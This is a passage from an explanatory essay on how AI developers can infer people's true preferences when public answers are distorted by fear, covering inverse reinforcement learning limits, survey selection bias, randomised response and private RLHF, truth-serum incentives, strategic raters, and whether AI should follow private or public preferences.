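Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They suppose that an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, including when alone. They describe the person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains every bias and mistake. Fear of the neighbours could be part of the planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so the behaviour alone cannot show what the person wants.

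The teacher who backs the clinic ban in public but opposes it on an anonymous form may oppose the ban and fear her neighbours. Or she may support it, but answer carefully when others will hold her to her words and carelessly when nobody will. Both explanations fit everything she does. Comparing public and private answers therefore relies on the assumption that people reveal what they want in private.

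Scientists often choose between rival explanations by taking the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation of a person's behavior by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. In another, the person wants only to do exactly what they do. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always acts against those wants. Without further assumptions, an AI cannot rule out reward functions under which its actions would be at least half as bad as the worst possible.

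Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. Observation cannot supply these, much as David Hume argued that no statement about how things are can establish how they ought to be. People constantly judge that somebody is acting against their own interests, and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. "People are more sincere when nobody can punish them" is a plausible example. (Whether an AI should follow what people say in private is a separate question.)

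One objection to the argument about simplicity is that it would also apply to physics, where simplicity works well. A law that merely lists everything that happens could "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, people can use either one. An AI trying to serve someone can't choose so freely, because two accounts of the person can predict the same behaviour but recommend opposite actions.

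A better objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture, based partly on the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But human behaviour is complicated, so the sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest that fits. Even then, an AI would be relying on a small difference, because the mirror image would be only slightly longer.

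Researchers could also look inside the mind. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and believe she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and believe, from his confident play, that his are better. She calls in both cases, but the program that produced the call would show whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from his behaviour. If Alice were human, researchers would first have to work out what her brain activity represents, which again requires assumptions.

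The theorem limits developers less than it might seem to, because they already make assumptions about how people act on their preferences. In the standard reward model, they assume that fear doesn't affect those actions. A better assumption could improve the result, though no amount of behavioural data would prove that assumption right.

### How much damage a wrong model does

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, usually relies on a simple model of behaviour. One model assumes that people always take the best option. Another, the Boltzmann model, assumes that they take better options more often, and with two options it gives the logistic formula above. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors these models tolerate.

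A model that assumes people always choose the best option works only if that assumption is exactly right. The Boltzmann model can be wrong about how people choose and still identify the best option, as long as people take each option at least some of the time and the best one most often. But to recover the full ranking of possible ways of behaving, it can be wrong only about how noisy people's choices are.

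For falsified answers, this means the size of the pressure matters less than whether it creates a false majority. If pressure raises the share choosing A from 20% to 40%, B is still the majority answer, although the preference for B looks weaker than it is. The same 20-point shift from 40% to 60% makes A the majority answer even though most people prefer B.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that small errors in the model can have very large effects. They measured how far the learned reward was from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that assumes even a slightly wrong rate at which people discount the future cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, where the two rewards are nearly unrelated. The Boltzmann model also gives no useful guarantee when the observed behaviour differs slightly from what it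 predicts. Two people with faint but opposite preferences behave almost alike, so a tiny error can make one look like the other.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out implausible rewards in advance might avoid some of them, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. Confusing two weak preferences may also do little harm, since neither person cares much. But the harm grows if training then pushes a chatbot hard in the wrong direction.

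*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for an expert observed in several environments. If a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in all of them, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. An expert slightly confused about a task would meet that condition, but one who feared an audience often would not, because the pressure changes from one setting to the next. Some methods produce a single reward by fixing a reference point in advance, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that this reward may not be the person's real one if the model of behaviour is wrong.

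### Options people did not dare to take

A learning program can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

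Fear can remove options just as inattention does. Suppose a resident could oppose the clinic ban, support it mildly or support it strongly. An opponent values these at 2, 1 and 0, and a supporter at 0, 1 and 2. Opposing it openly is too dangerous, so only the two kinds of support are really available, and she chooses mild support. If opponents and supporters were equally likely to begin with, the Boltzmann model gives these results:

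| Options the program assumes she had | Probability that she opposes the ban |
|---|---|
| Mild or strong support (correct) | 73% |
| All three | 50% |
| Opposition or mild support | 27% |

With the correct options, her mild support suggests that she was avoiding the stronger version. In the last row, the program treats the same words as a rejection of opposition, so it infers the reverse of the truth.

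Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where a robot inferred a person's goals from their route across a grid containing lava. The robot did worst when the person couldn't take the best route and had options missing from the robot's list. The average loss was then 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 when the list included all of the person's options. The median loss was zero in both cases, so the high average came from a few large losses. Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few. On the clinic street, that would replace a misleading 27% with an uninformative 50%.

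### Silence is not indifference

The most common missing option is to say nothing. In the earlier example of selective silence, 120 of view A's 400 supporters and 60 of its 600 opponents posted. A program that treats silence as indifference would classify 12% of people as supporters, 6% as opponents and 82% as indifferent, but 280 of the silent people support A and 540 oppose it. The more frightened a group is, the less it seems to care, so a system that weighs people's interests by how strongly they express them would neglect the people under most pressure.

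*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with feedback such as whether users copy an answer. People copy an answer only if they like it and bother to act. Someone may copy a useful fact for a report but enjoy a casual conversation without copying any of it. If users like 60% of a certain kind of answer and copy 30% of those they like, they copy 18% overall. They also like about 51% of the answers they don't copy, so counting every uncopied answer as a failure would be wrong about half the time.

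Wang and colleagues' method estimates the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that they act on it, then uses both to infer what each missing response probably means. They prove that this removes the bias if the resulting probabilities are correct. But a copying rate of 18% could also mean that users like 30% of the answers and copy 60% of those, so the method must find features that distinguish the two chances. Fear makes this harder. An answer on a dangerous subject may get few clicks because few people like it or because those who like it are afraid to click, and the same features of the answer would predict both the dislike and the fear. Wang and colleagues tested their method by hiding known ratings in three existing datasets and checking its results against them, which a company that has only clicks can't do.

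### Reweighting the people who speak

Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. Suppose a town has 500 younger and 500 older residents, and 60% of the younger ones and 20% of the older ones support view A. That is 40% of the town. If 40% of younger residents and 10% of older ones post, regardless of their opinion, 52% of the posts will support A. Giving the two age groups equal weight brings the estimate back to the correct 40%.

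That works because opinion does not affect who posts within each age group. Now suppose A's supporters post three times as often as its opponents at every age:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who post | 180 of 300 | 15 of 100 |
| Opponents who post | 40 of 200 | 20 of 400 |
| A's share of posts | 82% | 43% |
| True support | 60% | 20% |

A's share of all posts is 76%. Reweighting by age lowers it to 62%, which is still 22 points too high. Also weighting by education, region or income would help only to the extent that these explain why supporters speak and opponents do not. If two people have the same demographics but different opinions, and one stays silent because of that opinion, demographic weighting cannot correct the record.

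Reweighting can also make the results depend heavily on a few people. If only two members of a group of 500 speak, each of them counts as 250 people, and those two may be unusually brave.

### Modelling the decision to speak

Selection models try to estimate how opinion and silence are connected. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s for problems such as estimating what women without jobs would have earned. In a simple form,

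opinion = a + e

and a person speaks if

c + dz + w > 0

Here a is the average opinion, e is a person's departure from it, c is the general tendency to speak, and w covers personal reasons for speaking or staying silent. The speakers represent everyone if e and w are unrelated, but if the two are correlated, the speakers' average opinion is above or below a, and the model is meant to estimate by how much. A reliable estimate requires z, a variable that affects whether people speak but not what they think. Survey researchers sometimes use the identity of the interviewer as z, since some interviewers are better at persuading people to take part.

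Suppose a platform sends reminders to a random half of its users. Without a reminder, 20% of users state a view, and 65% of those who do support A. With a reminder, 50% state a view, and 56% of those who do support A. Stated support falls as more reluctant people speak. If it kept falling in a straight line, it would reach 41% once everyone had spoken. But the people who spoke only because of the reminder were evenly split, and if everyone still silent is split the same way, total support is 53%. The same data are consistent with either a minority or a majority for A, depending on what one assumes about the people who have said nothing.

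Heckman's original model settles this by assuming a particular bell-shaped distribution for e and w, but nobody can check that assumption for people who never speak. The choice of z also matters. A reminder brings in people who forgot or were busy, and they may have little in common with people who were afraid to speak. Hiding names would be more likely to bring in people who fear retaliation.

### Settling for a range

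Researchers can instead make a weaker assumption and work out every answer it allows. The economist Charles Manski did much to develop this approach. In the example with 180 posts from 1,000 people, 120 people posted in favour of A, so support is at least 12% if they were sincere. If all 820 silent people agreed with them, support would be 94%. The true figure lies between the two, but that range is too wide to be of much use. The range is wider still for text from the open internet, where no headcount exists.

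A limit on how unevenly people post narrows the range considerably. If A fills a share s of the posts and its holders post k times as often as everyone else, true support is

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s at 67%, the results are:

| How often A's holders post, relative to others | True support for A |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 80% |
| Equally often | 67% |
| 1.5 times as often | 57% |
| Twice as often | 50% |
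| Three times as often | 40% |

If A's holders post one to three times as often as its opponents, true support for A is between 40% and 67%. The table also shows that A has a real majority unless its holders post more than twice as often.

In Morales and Samahita's experiment, people with strongly liberal views were about 1.7 times as willing to publish them as people with strongly conservative views, which gives a rough idea of a realistic ratio. If the ratio on another subject were at most 1.7 in either direction, a 67% share of posts would imply true support of between 53% and 78%. However, the ratio could be much larger where speaking out can lead to prison.

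These calculations assume that people who post are sincere. If up to a tenth of the posts for A come from people who privately oppose it, the lower limit falls from 40% to 33%. Insincere posts therefore widen the range even when the imbalance in posting is limited.

### What outside information adds

Suppose A fills 67% of the posts and its true support is 40%. A developer who does not know the truth could narrow it down as follows, treating the sample results as if they came out at exactly 40%:

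| Information available | Range for true support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Posts alone | Almost anything | None |
| Posts and the number of silent people | 12–94% | Posts are sincere |
| Posts and a posting ratio of 1 to 3 | 40–67% | Posts are sincere and the ratio is right |
| 200 anonymous answers | 33–47% | Respondents are honest and typical |
| 1,000 anonymous answers | 37–43% | Respondents are honest and typical |
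| A secret ballot on the question | 40% of voters | Voters trust its secrecy |

Many people take part in secret ballots, and the results have real consequences, but ballots cover few questions and leave out people who do not vote. Their results can still help estimate support on other subjects. Suppose 40% of voters support a proposal, but 67% of posts about it are in favour. Supporters must then be posting three times as often as opponents. If 80% of posts on a related question favour the same side, applying the same ratio gives true support of 57%. But if that side posted five times as often on the new question, true support would be 44%, so borrowing a ratio is safest when speaking openly carries similar risks on both subjects.

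Private behaviour covers more subjects. A resident who praises the ban in public but sends her brother to the clinic has probably revealed something, because the choice matters to her. Her choice may still be hard to interpret, since she could think the clinic is bad for the town but good for her brother. Cummings and colleagues also point out that observation becomes less informative once people know about it, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep it secret. People can become more guarded when they discover secret monitoring, as may have happened after the Snowden leaks, so collecting data secretly could damage the record it was supposed to correct.

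Changes in visibility are most useful for measuring pressure itself. With 1,000 people in each group, the comparison of 60% in public with 40% in private would give an estimated Δr of 0.81, give or take 0.18. Platforms sometimes create such a test unintentionally, as X did when it hid who had liked which posts. But a result about likes does not apply to posts under a real name, or to countries where the authorities can obtain the data.

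Anonymous samples usually give the most information for the effort, but refusals to take part can undo much of the gain. If only 43% of those approached answer, as in the Russian survey of June 2022, and 40% of them support A, true support could be anywhere from 17% to 74% without assumptions about those who didn't answer. If most people answer and trust the promise of anonymity, 200 answers on a subject would reveal more about how many people hold each view than millions of extra posts. The posts would still help show what those views are and why people hold them.

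## How can people be asked so that an honest answer is safe?

Anonymous surveys help only if people dare to answer honestly. If a pollster only promises confidentiality, respondents must trust everyone who might ever see the data. Since the 1960s, researchers have been able to offer stronger protection by adding chance to the answers, so that even the person asking cannot tell what any individual thinks. Paying people for honesty, or making sure they gain nothing by exaggerating, solves other problems but does little for people who are afraid to answer honestly.

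### Two coins and a survey

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. His respondents used a spinner hidden from the interviewer, but two coins work just as well. Suppose a polling firm asks residents whether the drug-treatment clinic should stay open and tells them to toss two coins in private. Anyone who tosses two heads gives the opposite of their true answer, and everyone else tells the truth, so each person answers truthfully with probability p = 0.75.

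If a share T of residents really want the clinic to stay, the share who say "yes" is

L = pT + (1 − p)(1 − T)

The firm knows p and can count L, so it can solve for T:

T = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 45% say "yes", then T, the share who want the clinic to stay, is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. Among 1,000 residents, 300 of the 400 who do say "yes", and the coins make 150 of the other 600 say "yes", for a total of 450.

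A "yes" no longer proves anything about the person who gave it, but the protection is only partial. Anyone who knows that 40% of residents support the clinic can put the chance that a respondent supports it at 67% after a "yes" and 18% after a "no". Moving p closer to 0.5 would protect respondents more but make the survey less precise.

With p = 0.75, the variance of the estimate is four times that of a direct question with the same share of "yes" answers, because dividing by 2p − 1 = 0.5 doubles every random error. In a sample of 1,000, the 95% margin of error grows from about three points to about six. Randomised response is still much more precise than a typical list experiment. At this sample size, it is more accurate than a direct question once the sensitivity bias exceeds about three points, provided everyone follows the instructions.

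### Do people follow the instructions?

Tests are most useful when researchers already know the truth, and the results of such tests are mixed. Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment in 2011. In a 2016 study, Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people how they had voted and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the amendment, while randomised response came much closer.

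Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer had less success in 2013 with people in Germany who had been convicted of an offence. Just under 60% admitted it, whether the interviewer asked directly or used randomised response. In 2005, Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed six studies of this kind and found that people gave false answers about 38% of the time with randomised response and 42% in ordinary face-to-face interviews.

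The results are probably weak in part because the method requires some people to give an answer that sounds like a confession. A resident who opposes the clinic and tosses two heads is supposed to say "yes" to keeping it open, but may refuse. Leslie John and colleagues reported in 2018 that randomised response can produce lower estimates than a direct question, partly because people worry about how others will interpret a "yes".

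Such refusals distort the estimate more here than in an ordinary survey. If 10% of residents ignore the coins and always say "no", the share of "yes" answers falls from 45% to 40.5%, and the formula's estimate falls from 40% to 31%. If the same 10% always said "no" to a direct question and everyone else answered honestly, the estimate would be 36%.

People must also believe that their coin tosses are private. A website that tosses a digital coin could record the result, and respondents have no way to check. A safer method uses a fact that the firm does not know, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in the first three months of the year, which gives roughly the same odds as two coins.

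### Randomising the ratings that train AI

The same method works for preference data. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B could report the opposite a quarter of the time, and the developer would correct for it in training. Computer scientists call this protection local differential privacy, "local" because the answer is randomised before it leaves the rater. A procedure has privacy level ε if no report is more than e^ε times as likely from a person with one preference as from a person with another. A smaller ε means more privacy. With p = 0.75, a report of A is three times as likely from a rater who prefers A as from one who prefers B, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

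Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, worked out what this costs. If the reward model predicts that raters prefer A with probability P, the developer should expect them to report A with probability (2p − 1)P + (1 − p), and should fit that number to the reports. When 90% really prefer A and p is 0.75, for example, the developer should expect 70% to report it. Weng and colleagues proved that the upper limit on the resulting model's error grows by a factor of

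(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

compared with training on true labels. At ε = ln 3 the factor is 2. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the developer needs about four times as many ratings to make up for it.

| Privacy level ε | Reports that stay truthful | Most that one report can multiply the odds | Ratings needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 17 times |
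| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 4.7 times |
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 75% | 3 | 4 times |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 | 1.03 times |

No other way of randomising each label can improve much on this factor. Weng and colleagues also found that false labels do more harm, by the same factor, if they enter after the randomising, as in the case of the residents who ignored their coins. In small experiments, they trained GPT-2 Large, an old model, on about 1,400 to 1,700 comparisons at ε = 0.5. Three ways of correcting for the noise worked about equally well.

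*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests of a method called PrivDPO. In ordinary DPO, each comparison pushes the model towards the preferred answer, and the push is stronger if the model currently favours the other one. PrivDPO randomises the push. At ε = ln 3, a push of 0.5 has a three-in-four chance of becoming a push of 1.0 towards the preferred answer and a one-in-four chance of becoming a push of 1.0 away from it, so the average is still 0.5.

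Researchers trained models on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of 161,000 comparisons. They then measured how often each model favoured the answer people had chosen in new pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Labels flipped, no correction (ε = 1) | PrivDPO (ε = 1) | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
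| Llama3.2-3B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

PrivDPO loses only one to three points, even though about 27% of the ratings push the model in the wrong direction. The loss is probably small because the dataset is large enough that extra ratings would add little. With stronger privacy (ε = 0.5), Qwen's accuracy under PrivDPO fell to 59.4%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and repeated runs varied by about one point.

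In this experiment, the company training the model still holds everyone's true choices. Jiang and colleagues aim to protect raters from outsiders who study the finished model, which doesn't help a rater who fears the company. However, the size of each PrivDPO push depends only on which answer the randomised label favours, so raters could randomise their own labels before submitting them and the company could apply exactly the same pushes. The accuracy figures should therefore carry over to a version that also hides the true choices from the company.

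The same question of who holds the raw data arises with surveys. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained models to reproduce answers from the World Values Survey and from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results by country. On GlobalOpinionQA, ordinary training raised the similarity between the model's answers and the public's from 0.686 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. With randomised labels, the score was 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5. The score at ε = 5 nearly matches ordinary training, but only about 2% of the labels on a four-option question change at that setting, which is very little protection. On the World Values Survey, the researchers added noise only after combining people's answers, so the method could not have reassured anyone nervous about answering.

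### What the noise leaves exposed

Protection weakens when one person rates many items that reveal the same thing. Suppose ten comparisons all depend on a rater's view of religion, and eight of the ten randomised reports point one way. At ε = ln 3, the reports together multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now be 99.9% sure which one the rater holds. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticises existing methods because their guarantees either get worse as a user contributes more or require so much noise that the model performs worse.

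Randomising the choice also does not hide the question, so *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats prompts and answers as potentially sensitive too. An exposed question matters little for paid raters who judge prompts the client supplies, but a great deal for someone who asks a chatbot about a banned party and then presses thumbs-up, because that conversation reveals more than the rating does.

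All of these experiments added noise to answers that people had already given, or to artificial data. They measure what the developer loses by protecting privacy, but not how many raters would report a preference they would otherwise have hidden. The noise brings no benefit if nobody was hiding anything, or if raters do not understand or trust the protection, because the frightened ones will keep giving the safe answer.

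### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

Economists have tried to reward honest answers directly. A quiz can pay for correct answers, but nobody holds an answer key for opinions. In 2004 the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a way around this, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer then scores

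ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

so people earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group expected. (The average is a geometric mean, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.)

Suppose 40% of residents say the clinic should stay open, but the average prediction was 25%. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. At £10 a point, people who said "yes" earn about £7 more than those who said "no".

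The method rewards honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. A resident who wants the clinic to stay will usually estimate more support for it than an opponent would, so she expects her true answer to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy in a large group if everyone else is honest and people draw conclusions from their own views in a consistent way.

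Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012. The reward was a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. Of those offered the incentive, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The incentive seems to have helped, but the respondents were already anonymous.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same comparison to answer factual questions. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know better expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than people predict, and this "surprisingly popular" answer is the right one. Preferences have no correct answer to recover. If keeping the clinic open is surprisingly popular in an anonymous survey, residents have underestimated support for it, perhaps because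 supporters keep quiet, but that doesn't make it the better policy.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people according to how well their answers help predict someone else's. The full method can reward honesty, but the organiser has to know in advance how different people's opinions are related. A cruder version pays raters for agreeing with each other, which encourages conformity. If 70% of raters prefer A, a rater who prefers B earns more by reporting A. Developers create a similar pressure if they treat disagreement as a sign of poor work, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often filter out items on which raters disagree.

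*Users as Annotators* (2025) tests the quality of users' ratings by showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model and checking whether they prefer the stronger model's. This can detect careless clicking but not fear, since a frightened rater can easily pick the better-written answer on harmless subjects.

### Why £7 does not buy courage

A person weighs any of these payments against what she expects to lose by answering honestly. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that her answer will leak, and that a leak would cost her a job worth £20,000 to her. Her expected loss from honesty is £200, and the truth serum payment is £7. The payment would outweigh that loss only if she thought the chance of a leak was below about one in 3,000.

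A larger payment can reveal a respondent's answer. Everyone who said "yes" gets the same bonus, so an employer or spouse who sees the amount may be able to work out how she answered. Donating the bonus to a shared fund avoids this but weakens the incentive.

Prelec's proof also assumes that everyone else is honest. If most supporters of the clinic say "no" out of fear, and everyone expects them to, "yes" may no longer be a surprisingly common answer. The method could then reward supporters for saying "no". These payments best suit people who might otherwise be lazy or slightly embarrassed, while people with a lot to lose need a lower risk of being exposed.

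### Raters who lie to get their way

Some raters instead want their opinion to count for more than it should. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a standard reward model with enough data ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that people prefer an answer to one drawn at random. Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate this way of ranking.

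Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 8 to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend that A is the worst answer, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7. The only preference they misreport is the one between A and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists possible defences, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate and forms of feedback that collect more than a simple choice.

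In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for a strategyproof training method, meaning one where no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each rater cares only about how the final model behaves, and that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the model's answers, such as brevity or warmth.

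Even one strategic rater can provably make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. But with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

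Kleine Buening and colleagues' compromise uses medians. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2, but the third rater can raise it to 101 by claiming a weight of 300. The median is also 2, and it stays at 2 if the third rater claims any higher weight. The method takes the median weight for each feature, allows for uncertainty in the estimates and picks the model that does best in the worst plausible case. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but this gain shrinks as each of them makes more comparisons.

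The guarantee also depends on the developer being able to produce any combination of features, such as an answer that is both very brief and very warm. The method loses some accuracy, because a median can differ from the average when there are few raters. And if people with strong feelings are in the minority, the median may not reflect how much they care.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine people's preferences rather than how to estimate them. They show that a strategyproof method, one in which nobody gains by lying, amounts to giving each participant their favourite from a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on what the others reported. One example is a separate vote on each question the model will face. Exaggerating doesn't help because every vote counts the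 same. Another is to choose a participant at random and follow that person's preferences. A lie then matters only if the liar is chosen, in which case it produces a model the liar likes less. Under both methods, a minority with strong preferences cannot outweigh a lukewarm majority, even when letting it do so would make people happier overall.

### Telling strategy from fear

These methods do not help a rater who is afraid, because the rater fears who will see the rating, not what the model will do with it. A median may protect the model from a few frightened raters, as it does from a few manipulators. But if more than half of the raters report what they think the client wants, the median will be false too.

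| | Wants to steer the model | Is afraid of being seen |
|---|---|---|
| Likely false answer | Exaggerates their own view or marks down a strong rival | Moves towards the answer others expect |
| If nobody can see the rating | Keeps lying | Has less reason to lie |
| If the rating cannot affect the model | Has no reason to lie | Keeps lying |
| Remedy | Medians, one vote per question | Anonymity, randomised response |

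Methods that protect frightened raters can also help manipulators. Anonymity makes it easier to lie without consequences or to register several times. Randomised response at p = 0.75 halves the average influence of an honest rater's label, and the developer's correction doubles it to compensate. A manipulator who ignores the coins avoids the halving but still benefits from the doubling, so their label has twice the influence of an honest rater's on average. A platform that uses either method still has to check that each account belongs to a different person.

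Developers can find out which problem they have by varying two things at random: who can see a rating, and whether it will be used in training. If ratings change when fewer people can see them, raters were probably afraid. If they change when raters learn that the ratings will not affect any model, some were probably trying to steer it. (They may also have stopped paying attention, so the test needs a few questions with obvious answers.)

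### Designing the rating task

Conitzer and colleagues ask how raters' "expressed judgments relate to their actual preferences", and much of the answer depends on who stores which data. The vendor that pays raters has to know their names but doesn't need to see their answers on sensitive items. The AI company needs those answers without the names, so raters could send their ratings straight to it under codes that change with each batch. The company could then no longer follow one person's work over time, so it would have to check quality on neutral questions, for which it could keep a permanent code for each rater. It should also never cut a rater's pay or work because of an opinion, since raters will soon learn which opinions cost them money.

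Declining to answer has to be free and inconspicuous. If raters lose money by skipping a question, many will answer anyway, and if only dissenters skip, skipping reveals their dissent. Software can hide why an answer is missing by skipping each sensitive question for a random share of raters. Suppose 5% of raters would decline a question about religion. If the software skips it for 20% of raters, 24% of the answers will be missing, and the software will have caused five in six of those gaps. "I have no opinion" should be a separate choice, because having no opinion is different from declining to give one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

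Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting people choose how to give feedback, for example as a comparison, a range such as "between 7 and 9", or free text. A range might suit a cautious rater because it commits them to less. Free text is riskier, since a person's writing style can identify them.

Repeating or rewording a question reveals unstable answers, but not answers that a person falsifies consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in different sessions, varying the wording and randomising the order, and argue that even a small set of repeats would be useful. Repetition weakens the protection that randomised response gives, though, because two freshly randomised reports on the same item can multiply an observer's odds about the true answer by nine instead of three. RAPPOR, Google's 2014 system for collecting browser statistics, deals with this by randomising an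 answer once and reusing the result. But reused results always match, so they cannot show whether a rater is consistent. Developers could avoid the conflict by testing consistency only on harmless items.

Of these features, only random variation in visibility measures pressure. A company might tell one group of raters that the client will see their ratings next to a permanent code, and tell another group that the client will see only totals. Both statements would have to be true. If raters split about evenly on a question, detecting a five-percentage-point shift would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. If the second group also used the two coins, each group would need about 3,900. The company could not make up for having too few people by collecting more ratings from the same few hundred.

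Few public datasets have any of these features. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because they have a few repeated or reworded items, which more widely used collections lack. Jiang and colleagues describe Anthropic-HH as recording only which of two answers a person preferred. No public preference dataset seems to have been collected by asking raters to randomise their own answers, or by randomly varying who could see those answers.

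## Should AI follow private preferences, public ones, or both?

Even a developer who knew exactly what people say in public and what they would say if nobody could hold it against them would still have to decide which an AI should act on. Private preferences are usually the better guide to what people want. But an AI should not help with every private wish, and a method for uncovering hidden views can hurt the people who hid them. Often the AI does not have to choose, because it can describe both kinds of preference and can know about a wish without granting it.

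### Why private preferences have the stronger claim

On the street of ten neighbours, nine at first backed the clinic ban in public, although in private only four leaned towards it and five against. If an AI adviser told the council to pass the ban because nine in ten residents supported it, the council would disappoint more people than it pleased. Elster (1986) points out in *The Market and the Forum* that a decision based on expressed preferences could even be one that everybody privately likes less than some alternative.

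In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defines a society's welfare as the average of its members' utilities, and each person's utility by what that person prefers. To compare two policies, he asks which one you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Someone who imagines being the teacher would care about losing the clinic, whatever the teacher had written about it online.

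Following public statements also rewards intimidation. In the earlier example of ten evenly split residents, frightening two opponents into supporting the ban cut the opponents' share from 50% to 30%. An AI that took those statements at face value would overstate support for the ban by 20 points and repeat the inflated figure to people who had never seen the threats. If the AI followed private preferences, the threats would still hurt the victims but would not change its estimate of the town's views.

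Harsanyi's theory could justify giving extra weight to people who speak up, because he treats willingness to take risks as evidence of a strong desire, as when somebody escapes a despotic government to get a university education. By that reasoning, an opponent who posts despite the threats cares more than one who stays silent. This is fair if both face the same danger, but a retired resident may risk only an unpleasant evening, while the teacher risks her job. Treating courage as a measure of desire therefore favours people with little to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a related argument for secret ballots, that the least advantaged are probably the most exposed to coercion because they depend more on others.

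### Wishes that people are right to hide

Some people hide a preference because it is cruel. For example, a tenth of the town might enjoy seeing the clinic's patients humiliated. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation, however many people shared them. He reasoned that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and sympathy cannot oblige anyone to help a sadist hurt others.

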